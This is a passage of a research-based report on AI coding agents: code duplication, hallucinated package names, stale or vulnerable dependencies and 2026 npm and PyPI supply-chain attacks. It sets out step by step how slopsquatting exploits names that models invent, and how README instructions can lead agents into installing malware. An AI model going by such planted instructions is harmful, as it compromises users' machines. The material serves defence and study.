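Ma and colleagues also told the agents not to modify existing files, which may have encouraged them to rewrite code instead of reusing it. When an old function almost fits, a programmer would normally generalize it or move the shared part into a helper that both functions can call. These agents had to call the old function exactly as it was or write the logic again, so the benchmark may exaggerate how much they duplicate in ordinary work, where they could change it. On the other hand, the request reminded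 them of their earlier functions, which few users would do, and Qwen's rate was far worse without that reminder. Two other benchmarks that Ma and colleagues cite, SlopCodeBench and LoopsBench, also found growing redundancy or bloated changes over long tasks.

### Agents and people in the same project

RepoReuse has no human participants, so it cannot show whether people would have done better. Huang and colleagues compared people and agents using pull requests from the same collection that Twist and Zhang used, which ends in August 2025. They measured redundancy in one project, crewAI, a Python framework for building agents, with 617 pull requests by people and agents.

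Their method looks for type 4 clones. A model converts every function into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for functions that do similar things. For each function that a pull request adds, the program finds the most similar function already in the project and records how similar the two are, with 1 meaning a near-perfect match. The pull request's Max Redundancy Score is the highest of these values. If it adds three functions whose closest matches score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, its score is 0.8. Huang and colleagues excluded functions that the pull request had only moved or renamed, since these would look like perfect clones.

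The average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Agents' pull requests were more redundant by this measure, but it is hard to say by how much. A maximum tends to rise with the number of values, so an agent that adds ten functions will usually score higher than a person who adds two, even if each function is equally original. Huang and colleagues do not adjust for this. They also do not establish what score marks a real clone, and an average of 0.29 is far from 1. The result is consistent with RepoReuse, but it would be weak evidence on its own because it comes from one project and from agents that are now more than a year old.

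Huang and colleagues also studied how reviewers reacted, this time in 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects. A language model sorted the review comments by emotion, and most were neutral. Comments on agents' pull requests expressed more joy and sadness, and less anger, disgust, fear and surprise, than comments on people's. They argue that agents' code looks plausible, so reviewers relax and miss the duplication.

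That may be true, but Huang and colleagues did not check whether reviewers were kinder to the more redundant pull requests, and the reactions come from many projects while the redundancy scores come from one. Reviewers may also see little point in getting angry at a program. The comparison does suggest that reviewers' complaints are not a reliable way to detect duplication.

### Trends across many repositories

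GitClear has published the largest figures on duplication. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) describes GitClear's latest study, conducted with GitKraken, which makes programming tools. The study covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026, with AI assisting in about a quarter of commits (saved sets of changes). Duplication, meaning five or more meaningful lines in a row that repeat others, rose by 81%. Moved code fell by 70%. Programmers move code, for example, to turn a useful passage into a function that other files can call.

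LeadDev reports the rise in duplication relative to "pre-AI times". It gives 2023 as the starting point only for the revision of code more than a year old, which fell by 74%. The data begin in 2023, so that is probably the base year for duplication too. But AI tools were already available by then, since GitHub's Copilot was open to some programmers in 2021 and ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

LeadDev also overstates the result by treating the fall in moved code as a 70% fall in reuse. An agent can reuse an existing function by calling it, without moving any code. The number of calls to other functions in new commits measures reuse more directly, and it fell by 35%. The duplication figure understates duplication because it counts repeated lines, so it would miss most type 4 clones, including most of the 262-line rewrite in seaborn.

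GitClear has reported the same trend for years. Harding (2024), the company's chief executive, compared code from 2023 to the work of "an itinerant contributor" who repeats what a project already has. GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) found that copied lines had outnumbered moved lines for the first time. Its *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* reports that copied code rose from 8% of changes in 2021 to 18% in 2025, while moved code fell from 25% to under 10%. LeadDev reports that the increase in duplication had slowed by 2026.

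None of this shows that AI caused the change. In those years, companies also laid off programmers or started new products, and the mix of projects in GitClear's data may have shifted towards young ones, which have little old code to move or revise. In earlier work, GitClear did not observe who was using AI. The slides in LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025) compared the trend in the code with each year's level of AI use, taken from developer surveys.

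The size of the fall also suggests that AI wasn't the only cause. If a quarter of commits were AI-assisted and contained no moved code, and all other commits moved as much as before, moved code would have fallen by 25%, not 70%. AI could still account for the whole fall if AI-assisted commits were about seven times as large as the others, or if GitClear failed to identify many AI-assisted commits. Otherwise, people must have changed how they work even when they weren't using AI.

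Comparing AI users with non-users doesn't solve the problem either, because the two groups differ in more than their use of AI. GitKraken's *The AI Multiplier Effect* warns that senior engineers and startups adopt AI early, and that their output would look impressive even without it.

A better design is to follow the same projects before and after they adopt a tool and compare them with similar projects that did not adopt it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examines projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, and tracks their share of duplicated lines, number of warnings and code complexity each month. Bowley, in *AI Is still making code worse*, describes a Carnegie Mellon study of more than 800 projects with a control group, in which complexity rose faster in the projects that used AI, even after allowing for the amount of code added. This is stronger evidence that AI tools affect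 code quality, but the rise in complexity doesn't show that duplication rose too, because a long function with many branches can be complex without repeating any code.

*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre et al., 2026), the most recent study of whole projects, found no general increase in repetition. It compared 50 long-lived open-source projects as they stood in 2021, 2024 and 2026, by which time agents had begun contributing. Functions within the Java projects became less similar to one another, and the Python projects showed no significant change. Standard quality measures, including duplicated lines, stayed largely stable.

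These findings conflict less than they seem to, because GitClear counts what programmers change, while Marchezan and colleagues measured everything in the repository, most of which probably predates agents. A few dozen new clones would hardly affect the average similarity of thousands of old functions. Established projects may also have maintainers who reject duplicates, whereas the shop's developer might glance at a new file, see that it works, and accept it.

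## What happens when an agent names a package that does not exist?

If the project contains nothing suitable, the agent may decide to install a package, and it has to get the name right. People also get names wrong, and attackers exploit this by typosquatting, which is registering a name close to a popular package's and waiting for somebody to mistype it. In August 2026, an attacker published forty npm packages whose names misspelled `lodash`, `axios`, `react` and other well-known libraries. npm no longer carries them, but Kundu, writing for the security company CloudSEK, reports that each contained an install script that examined the computer, contacted the attacker's server and checked whether it was running on Windows.

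Language models sometimes name packages that have never existed, which researchers call package hallucination. The invented names usually look plausible. In a test in April 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote JavaScript that loaded `@opentelemetry/auto`, which does not exist, alongside the real `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. This name is fairly safe because only the owner of the `@opentelemetry` prefix can publish under it. Most names lack this protection, so anyone with an email address can claim an unused one. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews a newcomer's first upload.

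An attacker can therefore register the names that models invent. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word slopsquatting for this in April 2025, according to Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker asks one or more models thousands of programming questions and notes which packages in the answers are missing from the registry.
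2. The attacker publishes malicious packages under some of the missing names.
3. Later, a developer gives the same model, or a similar one, a related task.
4. The model writes code that needs one of the invented packages.
5. The developer or the agent runs the install command, and the registry delivers the attacker's package.
6. The malicious code runs, either during installation or when the program loads the package.

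The attacker doesn't need to contact the developer or tamper with the model, but the attack does require the model to invent the same package names repeatedly, which it often does. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* describes a test in which researchers ran the same prompts ten times, and 43% of the invented names appeared every time.

### How often models invent names

*We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen and colleagues (2025), the starting point for most later work, tested 16 models released in 2023 and 2024, which produced 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. In all, the models invented 205,474 different names.

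Those models are now obsolete. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models on the same questions in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. About half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. In November, Churilov looked up the package names in the live registries and published corrected figures that replace those in three earlier versions of the paper. A name counts as invented if no package had that name when the model produced it.

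| Model | Invented share of all package mentions | In Python | In JavaScript | Responses with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per response because it gave no usable code in almost a third of its responses.

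The best commercial model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.6%, so commercial models improved surprisingly little in two years. The rate of DeepSeek's open model is within the range of the four commercial models, but one model is not enough evidence that open models in general have caught up. The five models were not the strongest available, even in April, and GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning to save money.

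The rate of invented packages depends heavily on the question. In Churilov's test, it was about twice as high for model-written questions as for those from Stack Overflow. Hillah and colleagues gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, 189 ordinary Python tasks that call for well-known libraries, and found almost no invented packages. They had to add prompts that named obscure or made-up libraries to get enough invented packages to study. A developer who works with popular libraries will probably see far fewer than the table suggests.

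### Correct code that looks invented

A program that counts invented packages can easily misclassify correct code as a hallucination. For example, Python programmers install OpenCV as `opencv-python` but import it as `cv2`. If the program looks up `cv2` in the registry, it may record an invented package even though the code works.

Churilov's earlier versions made this mistake, and it was the largest source of error for every model. The corrections cut Claude Haiku 4.5's total from 1,394 invented mentions to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 removed were import names. With the old method, the same responses give rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. Spracklen and colleagues' figures probably contain some of the same errors, so comparing them with the corrected rates makes the newer models look slightly better than they should.

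The corrected count still includes an import name if the model also used it in an install command, because the installer fetches whatever package has exactly that name. An agent could easily make the mistake of using an import name in an install command. For example, when OpenCV is missing, Python's error message mentions `cv2`, so the obvious fix is to run `pip install cv2`.

*Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) found 28 hallucinated imports in 25 of 100 files, but these include nonexistent modules and classes inside real packages. Importing one of those makes the program fail, but an attacker can't exploit the error by registering a package under the missing name. The 25% therefore isn't comparable with the rates above, which count only packages.

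### Working out the exposure

Most invented names are harmless because nobody has registered them. Churilov found 2,282 different invented names, and within about six months somebody had registered 25 of them (1.1%). One of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, which could be attacks, legitimate new projects or names reserved by researchers.

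Suppose that, half a year after the test, a company's developers ask similar models for code and install everything the models name, 10,000 packages in total. At a rate of 4%, 400 of the mentions are invented. If 1% of those lead to a registered package, the company installs four packages that the models had made up. If one in 25 of these is malicious, the expected number of malicious installations is

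10,000 × 0.04 × 0.01 × 1/25 = 0.16.

If all 22 uninspected packages were also malicious, the last factor would be 23/25 and the result would be about 3.7. The true figure is probably near the lower end of the range, but there isn't enough data to confirm this.

The calculation also assumes that every invented name is equally common, when some come up far more often than others. The five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are under 5% of all the invented names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 times a model mentioned one, or 42%. Each shared name came up 26 times on average, compared with 1.7 times for the other names.

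An attacker who registers a shared name therefore reaches about fifteen times as many people. Each shared name would appear 1.6 times on average among the company's 400 invented mentions. If attackers registered 23 names, about 1% of the total, and chose only shared ones, the company would install 38 of their packages instead of four. An attacker can find these names the way Churilov did, for about $1,160 in model fees.

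Attackers do not seem to have done this on any scale so far. Only one of the 104 shared names gained an owner, and that package was empty, even though the list had been public since 30 April, when Churilov accidentally uploaded it to an open repository. The shared names attracted no more registrations than comparable unpublished names, although the study was too small to detect any increase smaller than one from 1% to about 10%. Outsiders also cannot register many of the shared names. PyPI prohibits certain names, and its security team reported that outsiders could register only 41 of the Python names on the original, longer list.

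More worryingly, the models suggested at least 23 names of malware packages that the registries had already removed.

### What changes when an agent runs the command

Churilov's rates come from models that answered once, without tools. An agent usually runs the install command itself. If the package doesn't exist, the registry returns a 404 error, the command fails, and the agent can look for the right name. The mistake then delays the work by a few seconds. Churilov did not test agents, but suggests that looking things up could entirely stop them from inventing package names.

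Installing a package that does not exist fails with an error, but only until somebody registers the name. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes a database tool whose documentation gave a command for `npx`, a program that downloads and runs npm packages. The package did not exist, so the command failed with a 404 error. If an attacker had registered the name, `npx` would have offered to install the package and asked "Ok to proceed?" Eriksen admits that he would have pressed `y`, because nothing in the prompt distinguishes malware from the real tool.

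The error message therefore catches only unregistered names, which are harmless. It might even make matters worse if the agent responds to a failed install by trying similar names until one works, because it would then install the first package whose name somebody had registered.

It is still unclear how often agents install invented packages. Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* tested coding agents, including some that could check the registry, and found one proposing a Python module that was not on PyPI. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) gives some grounds for optimism about names. It tested seven models in four harnesses with misleading setup instructions, and the agents were far better at noticing suspicious names than untrustworthy download sources.

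### Test packages and real attacks

Researchers created the best-known slopsquatting packages. In 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent Python package called `huggingface-cli`. Lanyado published an empty package under that name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Those downloads didn't necessarily come from developers following a model's recommendation, because security scanners and mirrors (servers that copy the whole registry) also download new packages.

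*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how Eriksen registered the unclaimed npm name `react-codeshift` on 14 January 2026. The name combines those of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. By then, 237 GitHub repositories mentioned it. All of them had copied it, directly or indirectly, from a single commit in October 2025 that added 47 model-written skills, which are files of instructions for agents. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is typical for a new package, and then between one and four a day. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the instructions.

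That is plausible, but the published figures cover only six days, and a person following the same instructions would look identical in them. One model wrote the name in a file and people copied that file, so the case does show that an invented name can spread without any model inventing it again.

*'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, July 2026) reported another demonstration, in which researchers used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

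Real malware is harder to connect with hallucination. The npm package `unused-imports` was malicious, and DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* describes it as a trap for developers who wanted `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* counts it as slopsquatting and cites about 233 downloads a week in early 2026. But a person could forget the prefix as easily as a model could. By then, npm had also put the package under a security hold, which replaces it with a harmless placeholder, so those downloads show that the wrong name was still in use, not that the malware was still spreading.

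The largest incident took place from 4 to 6 August 2026, when an attacker published more than 700 malicious packages on npm. The packages installed a program that steals data and gives the attacker remote control of the computer. Loupia (2026) states in the headline, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, that the packages exploit AI hallucinations. The original report, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, makes a similar claim in its title, but its text says only that the names appear to be "AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names." Randomly generated names would be unlikely to match the ones that models hallucinate. Someone could settle the matter by giving several models relevant programming questions and counting how many of the malicious packages' names they produce.

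The campaign is a problem for agents even if no model invented the package names. The packages had no install scripts, so npm 12's new restriction on scripts would not have stopped them. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the README told developers to load the package with `require()`, which was enough to start the infection. An agent that followed the README would also start it.

The malicious package in Churilov's data is the clearest link between a hallucination and an attack, because a model produced the package's name before the attacker registered it. But the attacker may have thought of the name independently, and nobody has reported a victim.

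### Why checking that a package exists is not enough

Checking that a package exists before installing it, as is usually advised, adds very little for an agent. Both the check and the install return a 404 if nobody has registered the name, and both succeed if an attacker has. The check is more useful for code that nobody will run right away, because it catches a broken dependency before the code reaches a colleague.

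A suggested name can also be wrong because it belongs to an unrelated package. Somebody who wants to extract tables from PDF files in Python needs `tabula-py`, but a model may suggest `pip install tabula`. Schipper (2026) found in *Slopsquatting* that `tabula` exists on PyPI, but it draws tables in plain text, does not handle PDFs, and was last updated in 2012. All four of the supposedly invented names that Schipper checked existed.

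Some detectors therefore examine a package's metadata, the information the registry publishes about it. The detector in *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) first looks up each name and rejects it if the registry returns a 404. If the package exists, a classifier uses ten features, including the name's length and its similarity to popular names, but relies mostly on the number of maintainers and whether the package links to a GitHub page.

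Raj and Sahu tested the detector on two Llama models' answers to 300 prompts, about a third of them designed to make the models invent packages. It flagged 179 package mentions, 90 of which named real packages. Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of the hallucinations were lookalikes or squatted names that an existence check would have missed.

That conclusion is too strong, because many of the flagged names are correct in an import statement. The name `pil` alone accounts for 36 of the 90 flags, and `import PIL` is how programmers load the image library Pillow. Another 18 flags come from `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are also correct import names. The detector has a table of such names but consults it only after a 404, so it never checks the table for these names, which exist on PyPI. Raj and Sahu chose this order so that an attacker who registers an import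 name can't use the table to get past the classifier. The precaution makes sense for install commands but produces false alarms on correct imports, so a better detector would treat the two separately.

An attacker can also add a GitHub link and list more maintainers. A package's age is harder to fake, though an attacker can register a package and wait. Hillah and colleagues' detector combines age with the number of releases, the author field and the description, and gives a probability instead of a verdict. A recent package with no named author starts at 3/10. Each time a reviewer clears such a package, the denominator grows by one, so after the first clearance the next package starts at 3/11, or about 0.27. In their test, using the metadata added ten flags, all for two recently registered packages that a registry lookup alone had accepted.

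Neither package is known to be malicious, and the prompts named both, so this doesn't show that the detector catches real slopsquatting. But a score of 0.30 seems reasonable for a young package with an anonymous author. A score that low wouldn't lead a company to automatically block every new project, but it still justifies checking a package before an agent installs it.

### Limiting the model to known names

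These checks examine a name after the model has written it. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead prevents the model from writing an unknown name. A registry's names form a finite list, so a program can check each part of a name against that list as the model writes it. Other researchers train models to unlearn invented names.

A language model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. Once the model writes `pip install` in a block of code, PackMonitor allows only tokens that can still lead to a name on the list, by setting the probability of all others to zero. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry.

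For example, a package list might contain only `opencv-python` and `openpyxl`. The model has written `pip install open` and gives the next token "cv" a probability of 50%, "py" 20%, and all other tokens a total of 30%. PackMonitor removes the other tokens and scales up the probabilities of "cv" to 50/70, or 71%, and "py" to 20/70, or 29%. Whichever token the model picks, it must then complete that package's name.

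Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor with a list of 706,618 PyPI names and five small models from 2023 and 2024. Without PackMonitor, between 3.3% and 8.4% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. PackMonitor reduced the rate to zero for every model, as its design guarantees. Asking the models to check their own answers only reduced it to between 2% and 7.6%. PackMonitor made responses 7% to 28% slower, adding at most about 0.6 seconds.

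PackMonitor guarantees only that a package's name is on its list, so it allows an attacker's package if that name is listed. Liu and colleagues recommend updating the list regularly so that the model can use new packages, but each update also admits any names that attackers have registered since the last one. An old list keeps out recent attacks, but it also keeps out every recent legitimate package, and PyPI grew to about 857,000 names by July 2026. A company could avoid this trade-off by using its own list of approved packages, which PackMonitor supports.

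The restriction may also replace an invented name with that of a real but unsuitable package. A model that would have invented a PDF library still has to complete the command, and it might choose `tabula`. Liu and colleagues measured whether the recommended packages existed, not whether they suited the task. The models scored the same with and without PackMonitor on HumanEval, a standard programming test, but its short exercises rarely require an install command, so PackMonitor would rarely have affected the output.

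For coding agents, the biggest gap is that this version checks only `pip install` commands in chat answers. An agent can also add a package's name to the project's manifest and install from it, and PackMonitor would miss that unless somebody extended it to those files or the harness blocked the edit. The method also requires control over how the model picks its tokens. A company that runs an open model can add it, but a developer who uses Claude Code or Codex would have to wait for Anthropic or OpenAI to do so. Until then, a check just before installation is more practical. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* found that such a check of names, sources and versions, combined with a short security instruction to the agent, stopped most of the attacks that otherwise succeeded.

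## How safe are the real packages that agents install?

An agent that has found a real, suitable package still has to choose a version. An old version may have a vulnerability that has been public for years, and a newly released one may contain malware that nobody has noticed yet.

### Versions with known vulnerabilities

Singla and colleagues measured how often agents choose vulnerable versions, using the same pull requests from December 2024 to August 2025 that Twist and Zhang studied. They compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people, which together made 117,062 dependency changes in seven package ecosystems. For each package that a pull request added or updated, they looked for advisories published before the pull request, so an author who had checked would have found the problem.

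| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions among them | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable choices for which a patched version existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable choices that need a major upgrade to repair | 340 (36.8%) | 85 (12.9%) |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Fixes minus vulnerable choices | −98 | +1,316 |

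Agents chose a vulnerable version about one and a half times as often as people did. Almost all of that gap comes from very old versions. Without the choices that need a major upgrade, the rates are 1.55% for agents and 1.43% for people. The vulnerabilities in the versions agents chose were less often critical (12%, against 23% for people).

The agents' much worse totals in the last row are hard to interpret because the agents and the people were doing different tasks. If a project asks its agent for ten new features and leaves the week's security advisories to a human maintainer, the maintainer will fix far more vulnerabilities even if both choose versions with equal care. There are signs that something like this happened. People made 9.6 dependency changes per pull request and agents made 1.6, so the human sample probably contains more large clean-ups. Removals were also a larger share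 of people's changes (37%, compared with 29.5% for agents), and deleting a vulnerable package counts as fixing it.

This problem affects the rates of 2.46% and 1.64% less, because they cover only packages that somebody added or updated. But the projects and languages may still have differed between agents and people, and Singla and colleagues present the human figures only as context. A known vulnerability also doesn't always endanger a project, which may never call the flawed function. The study does show that agents often overlooked a safer version that was already available, but it doesn't prove that they are more careless than people.

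### Why agents choose old versions

A model learns version numbers from its training data, which ends months before most people use the model. A version it writes from memory is therefore likely to be out of date. Sharma and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested this by comparing the versions that agents chose with the latest releases as of 2 October 2026. They call a dependency stale if its declaration does not resolve to the package's latest stable release. For example, `requests==2.31.0` is stale when version 2.34.2 is out, but `requests>=2.31.0` is not, because it lets the installer fetch the newer version.

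Their 60 tasks, ten for each of six ecosystems, asked for a feature that a very popular package provides, without naming the package. Two agents each did every task three times. Among the runs that used the intended package, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 declared a stale version in 29%, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%.

| Stale runs | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
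| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 | 54 of 139 |

The differences between ecosystems depend mostly on whether the agent had a convenient command for adding dependencies. `npm install`, `cargo add` and `uv add` (for Python) look up the newest release in the registry and write its version number into the manifest, so the agent doesn't have to know it. Agents that used these commands usually got the latest version. The Cargo runs that ended up with outdated versions were ones where the agent typed the version itself.

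GitHub Actions has no such command. A project lists the ready-made steps it wants in a workflow file, and both agents wrote lines such as `actions/checkout@v4` from memory, although version 7.0.1 was out. This ecosystem accounts for most of the stale runs. Without it, the rates fall to 10% for Opus (12 of 116) and 22% for DeepSeek (24 of 109). The tag `v4` normally moves to each new release within version 4, so these projects would still get any fixes published for that version.

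An agent using Maven can make up for a missing command by checking the registry's own version list. Opus did this in 24 of 30 runs, but DeepSeek did so in only 14. In all three runs of one task, DeepSeek wrote version 5.11.4 of the test library JUnit when the latest was 6.1.3. Looking up versions did not always help. DeepSeek twice used a search service whose index was out of date. Another time it found the latest MySQL connector, 26.7.0, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

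Some old versions were sensible choices. In one task, a Kotlin project had to run on Java 7, and both agents usually chose an old Kotlin release that still supported it. The experiment also didn't measure how many of the stale versions had known vulnerabilities, so the 29% and 39% can't be compared with the 2.46% in the pull requests. However, *Measuring Dependency Freshness in Software Systems* (2015), which Sharma and colleagues cite, found that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues.

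### A check that blocks the edit

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to prefer the latest stable release, but the agent may ignore the instruction. Sharma and colleagues built a tool, YUL, that enforces the instruction with a hook, a program that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point, in this case before each edit or command.

Suppose the agent tries to save a Python manifest containing `numpy==1.26.4`, `pandas<3` and `numpyfast`. Before the file is written to disk, YUL looks up each package in the registry. It finds that NumPy is at 2.5.4, that the pandas range excludes the latest release, 3.0.6, and that `numpyfast` doesn't exist. It blocks the edit and returns a message with the current NumPy version, a suggested pandas range of `>=3.0.6,<4.0.0`, and a request to replace `numpyfast` with a real package. YUL then checks the agent's next attempt too. It applies the same checks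 to commands that specify a version, but allows a plain `npm install react` because that fetches the latest release.

Sharma and colleagues then repeated all the tasks with YUL on. When the agent first chose an outdated version, it ended up using the latest release in 39 of 42 runs with Opus (93%) and 52 of 54 with DeepSeek (96%). Two of the Opus failures were in a part of the Cargo manifest that YUL doesn't read, and in the third the agent kept an old version for compatibility.

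DeepSeek, which had two failures, flagged YUL's advice as a possible prompt injection in 11 runs because the recommended releases were newer than its training data. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker has hidden in text the agent reads. DeepSeek once stated that "v7 doesn't exist", but it usually accepted the advice in the end, sometimes after checking it against GitHub. Opus never raised the objection. Claude Code's built-in instructions tell the model to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user, whereas OpenCode presented YUL's message as an ordinary error. Agents should generally be suspicious of unexplained instructions, so the harness should make clear where such a message comes from.

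The 93% and 96% figures measure only whether the agent ended up on the latest version, not whether the program still worked. DeepSeek switched to the latest release in every stale Maven run, even though some old Maven versions in the first round had been deliberate. A better hook would let the agent keep an old version if it gave a reason and the version had no open advisory.

YUL also assumes that the latest release is the safest one, which is usually true but can be disastrously wrong for a few hours.

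### Releases that turn malicious

Most malware on a registry comes in new packages with misleading names, which careful users can avoid. Malware in a new version of a package they already trust is much harder to avoid.

Two older attacks are well known. In 2018 the maintainer of `event-stream`, a popular npm package, handed it over to a volunteer, who added a dependency that stole bitcoin from users of one wallet program. In 2024 an attacker who had spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems. Both attacks went unnoticed for weeks.

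The programmer Filippo Valsorda sorted 18 compromises from 2024 and 2025 by cause. According to Willison's summary, five began with phishing, about five with stolen long-lived credentials, and four with badly configured GitHub Actions workflows. In three cases a maintainer had given access to the wrong person, and in one an attacker registered an expired domain.

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud started spreading through npm. Such worms search an infected developer's computer for credentials. If they find credentials that allow publishing on npm, they release infected versions of that developer's other packages, and the people who install those become the next victims. A second wave in November reached more than 600 packages, including some from the software companies Zapier, PostHog and Postman, according to Snyk, a security company. A worm has no single exposure time, because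 the registry has to find and remove each infected version separately.

### LiteLLM and axios

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use many language models, and it has about 15 to 20 million installs a week. Attackers had compromised Trivy, a security scanner the project used, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they probably used it to steal the project's credentials. On 24 March 2026 the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. One ran its code every time Python started, even if the program never imported LiteLLM, and collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets.

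LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the registry and did not receive the first report until 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. At the normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, there would have been roughly 258,000 installs in that time, so nearly half fetched a malicious version. The rest mostly came from users who had pinned an older version. A related attack on another Python package, `telnyx`, lasted 3 hours and 42 minutes.

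The attack might have lasted much longer if the malware had worked properly. Trend Micro explains that a bug made it keep starting copies of itself until the computer crashed, which is how people noticed it. Callum McMahon, who reported it to PyPI, used Claude to confirm that the package was malicious. Agent frameworks also helped to spread LiteLLM, because many depend on it and often didn't specify a version. Somebody could install the malware by installing one of those frameworks, without knowing that it included LiteLLM.

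One week later, after about two weeks of preparation, attackers compromised `axios`, a JavaScript library for requesting data over the internet that has more than 100 million downloads a week. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, who says they posed as the founder of a real company, invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and set up a video meeting. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. The update he installed was malware that gave the attackers control of his computer and npm account.

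At 00:21 UTC on 31 March, the attackers published axios 1.14.1. They didn't change the library's own code but added one dependency, `plain-crypto-js`, which contained the malware. A project with `^1.13.0` in its manifest and no lock file would have installed the new version automatically. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the first infection came after 89 seconds and that one security company found at least 135 infected systems among its customers. When users reported the problem on GitHub, the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. Another member of the project contacted npm directly, and npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15, just under three hours after 1.14.1 was published.

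Willison noticed that the malicious versions of axios and LiteLLM had no matching releases on GitHub, a warning sign that an agent could also have spotted. The malicious axios versions also lacked provenance, a signed record of where a release came from, according to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*. Axios normally publishes through an automated GitHub workflow, which creates this record.

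This check doesn't help if attackers take over the workflow itself. On 11 May 2026, attackers took over the workflow at TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm*. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that in August, ten malicious versions of a code generator all had valid provenance.

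### The attack on npm's caching libraries

The largest attack of 2026 would have directly threatened the web shop because it hit caching libraries. On 4 August, attackers compromised the maintainer of `keyv`, a library for storing values under keys, and released a worm that researchers call ChainDrop. The worm used stolen npm credentials to infect every other package the maintainer could publish (Elastic Security Labs, 2026), and spread from there to other organizations. StepSecurity (2026) counted 444 packages and 2,212 poisoned versions in under four hours, and the number was still rising. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* gives a lower count of more than 1,300 versions, probably because the agency counted at a different time or in a different way.

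One of the poisoned releases was `keyv` 6.0.0. A project with `^5.0.0` in its manifest would not have received it, because the caret excludes new major versions. But an agent could have installed it that afternoon by running `npm install keyv`, or by typing an older version from memory and then following YUL's advice to use the latest. Installing the latest version keeps agents off stale releases but exposes them to this kind of attack.

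ChainDrop relied on an install script, so npm 12, which had come out the month before, would have blocked it by default.

In August, attackers compromised the Rust package `arrayref` with another fake video call. Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026) reports that in November, attackers used stolen maintainer accounts to publish a malicious version of `bee-js`, a library for the storage network Swarm.

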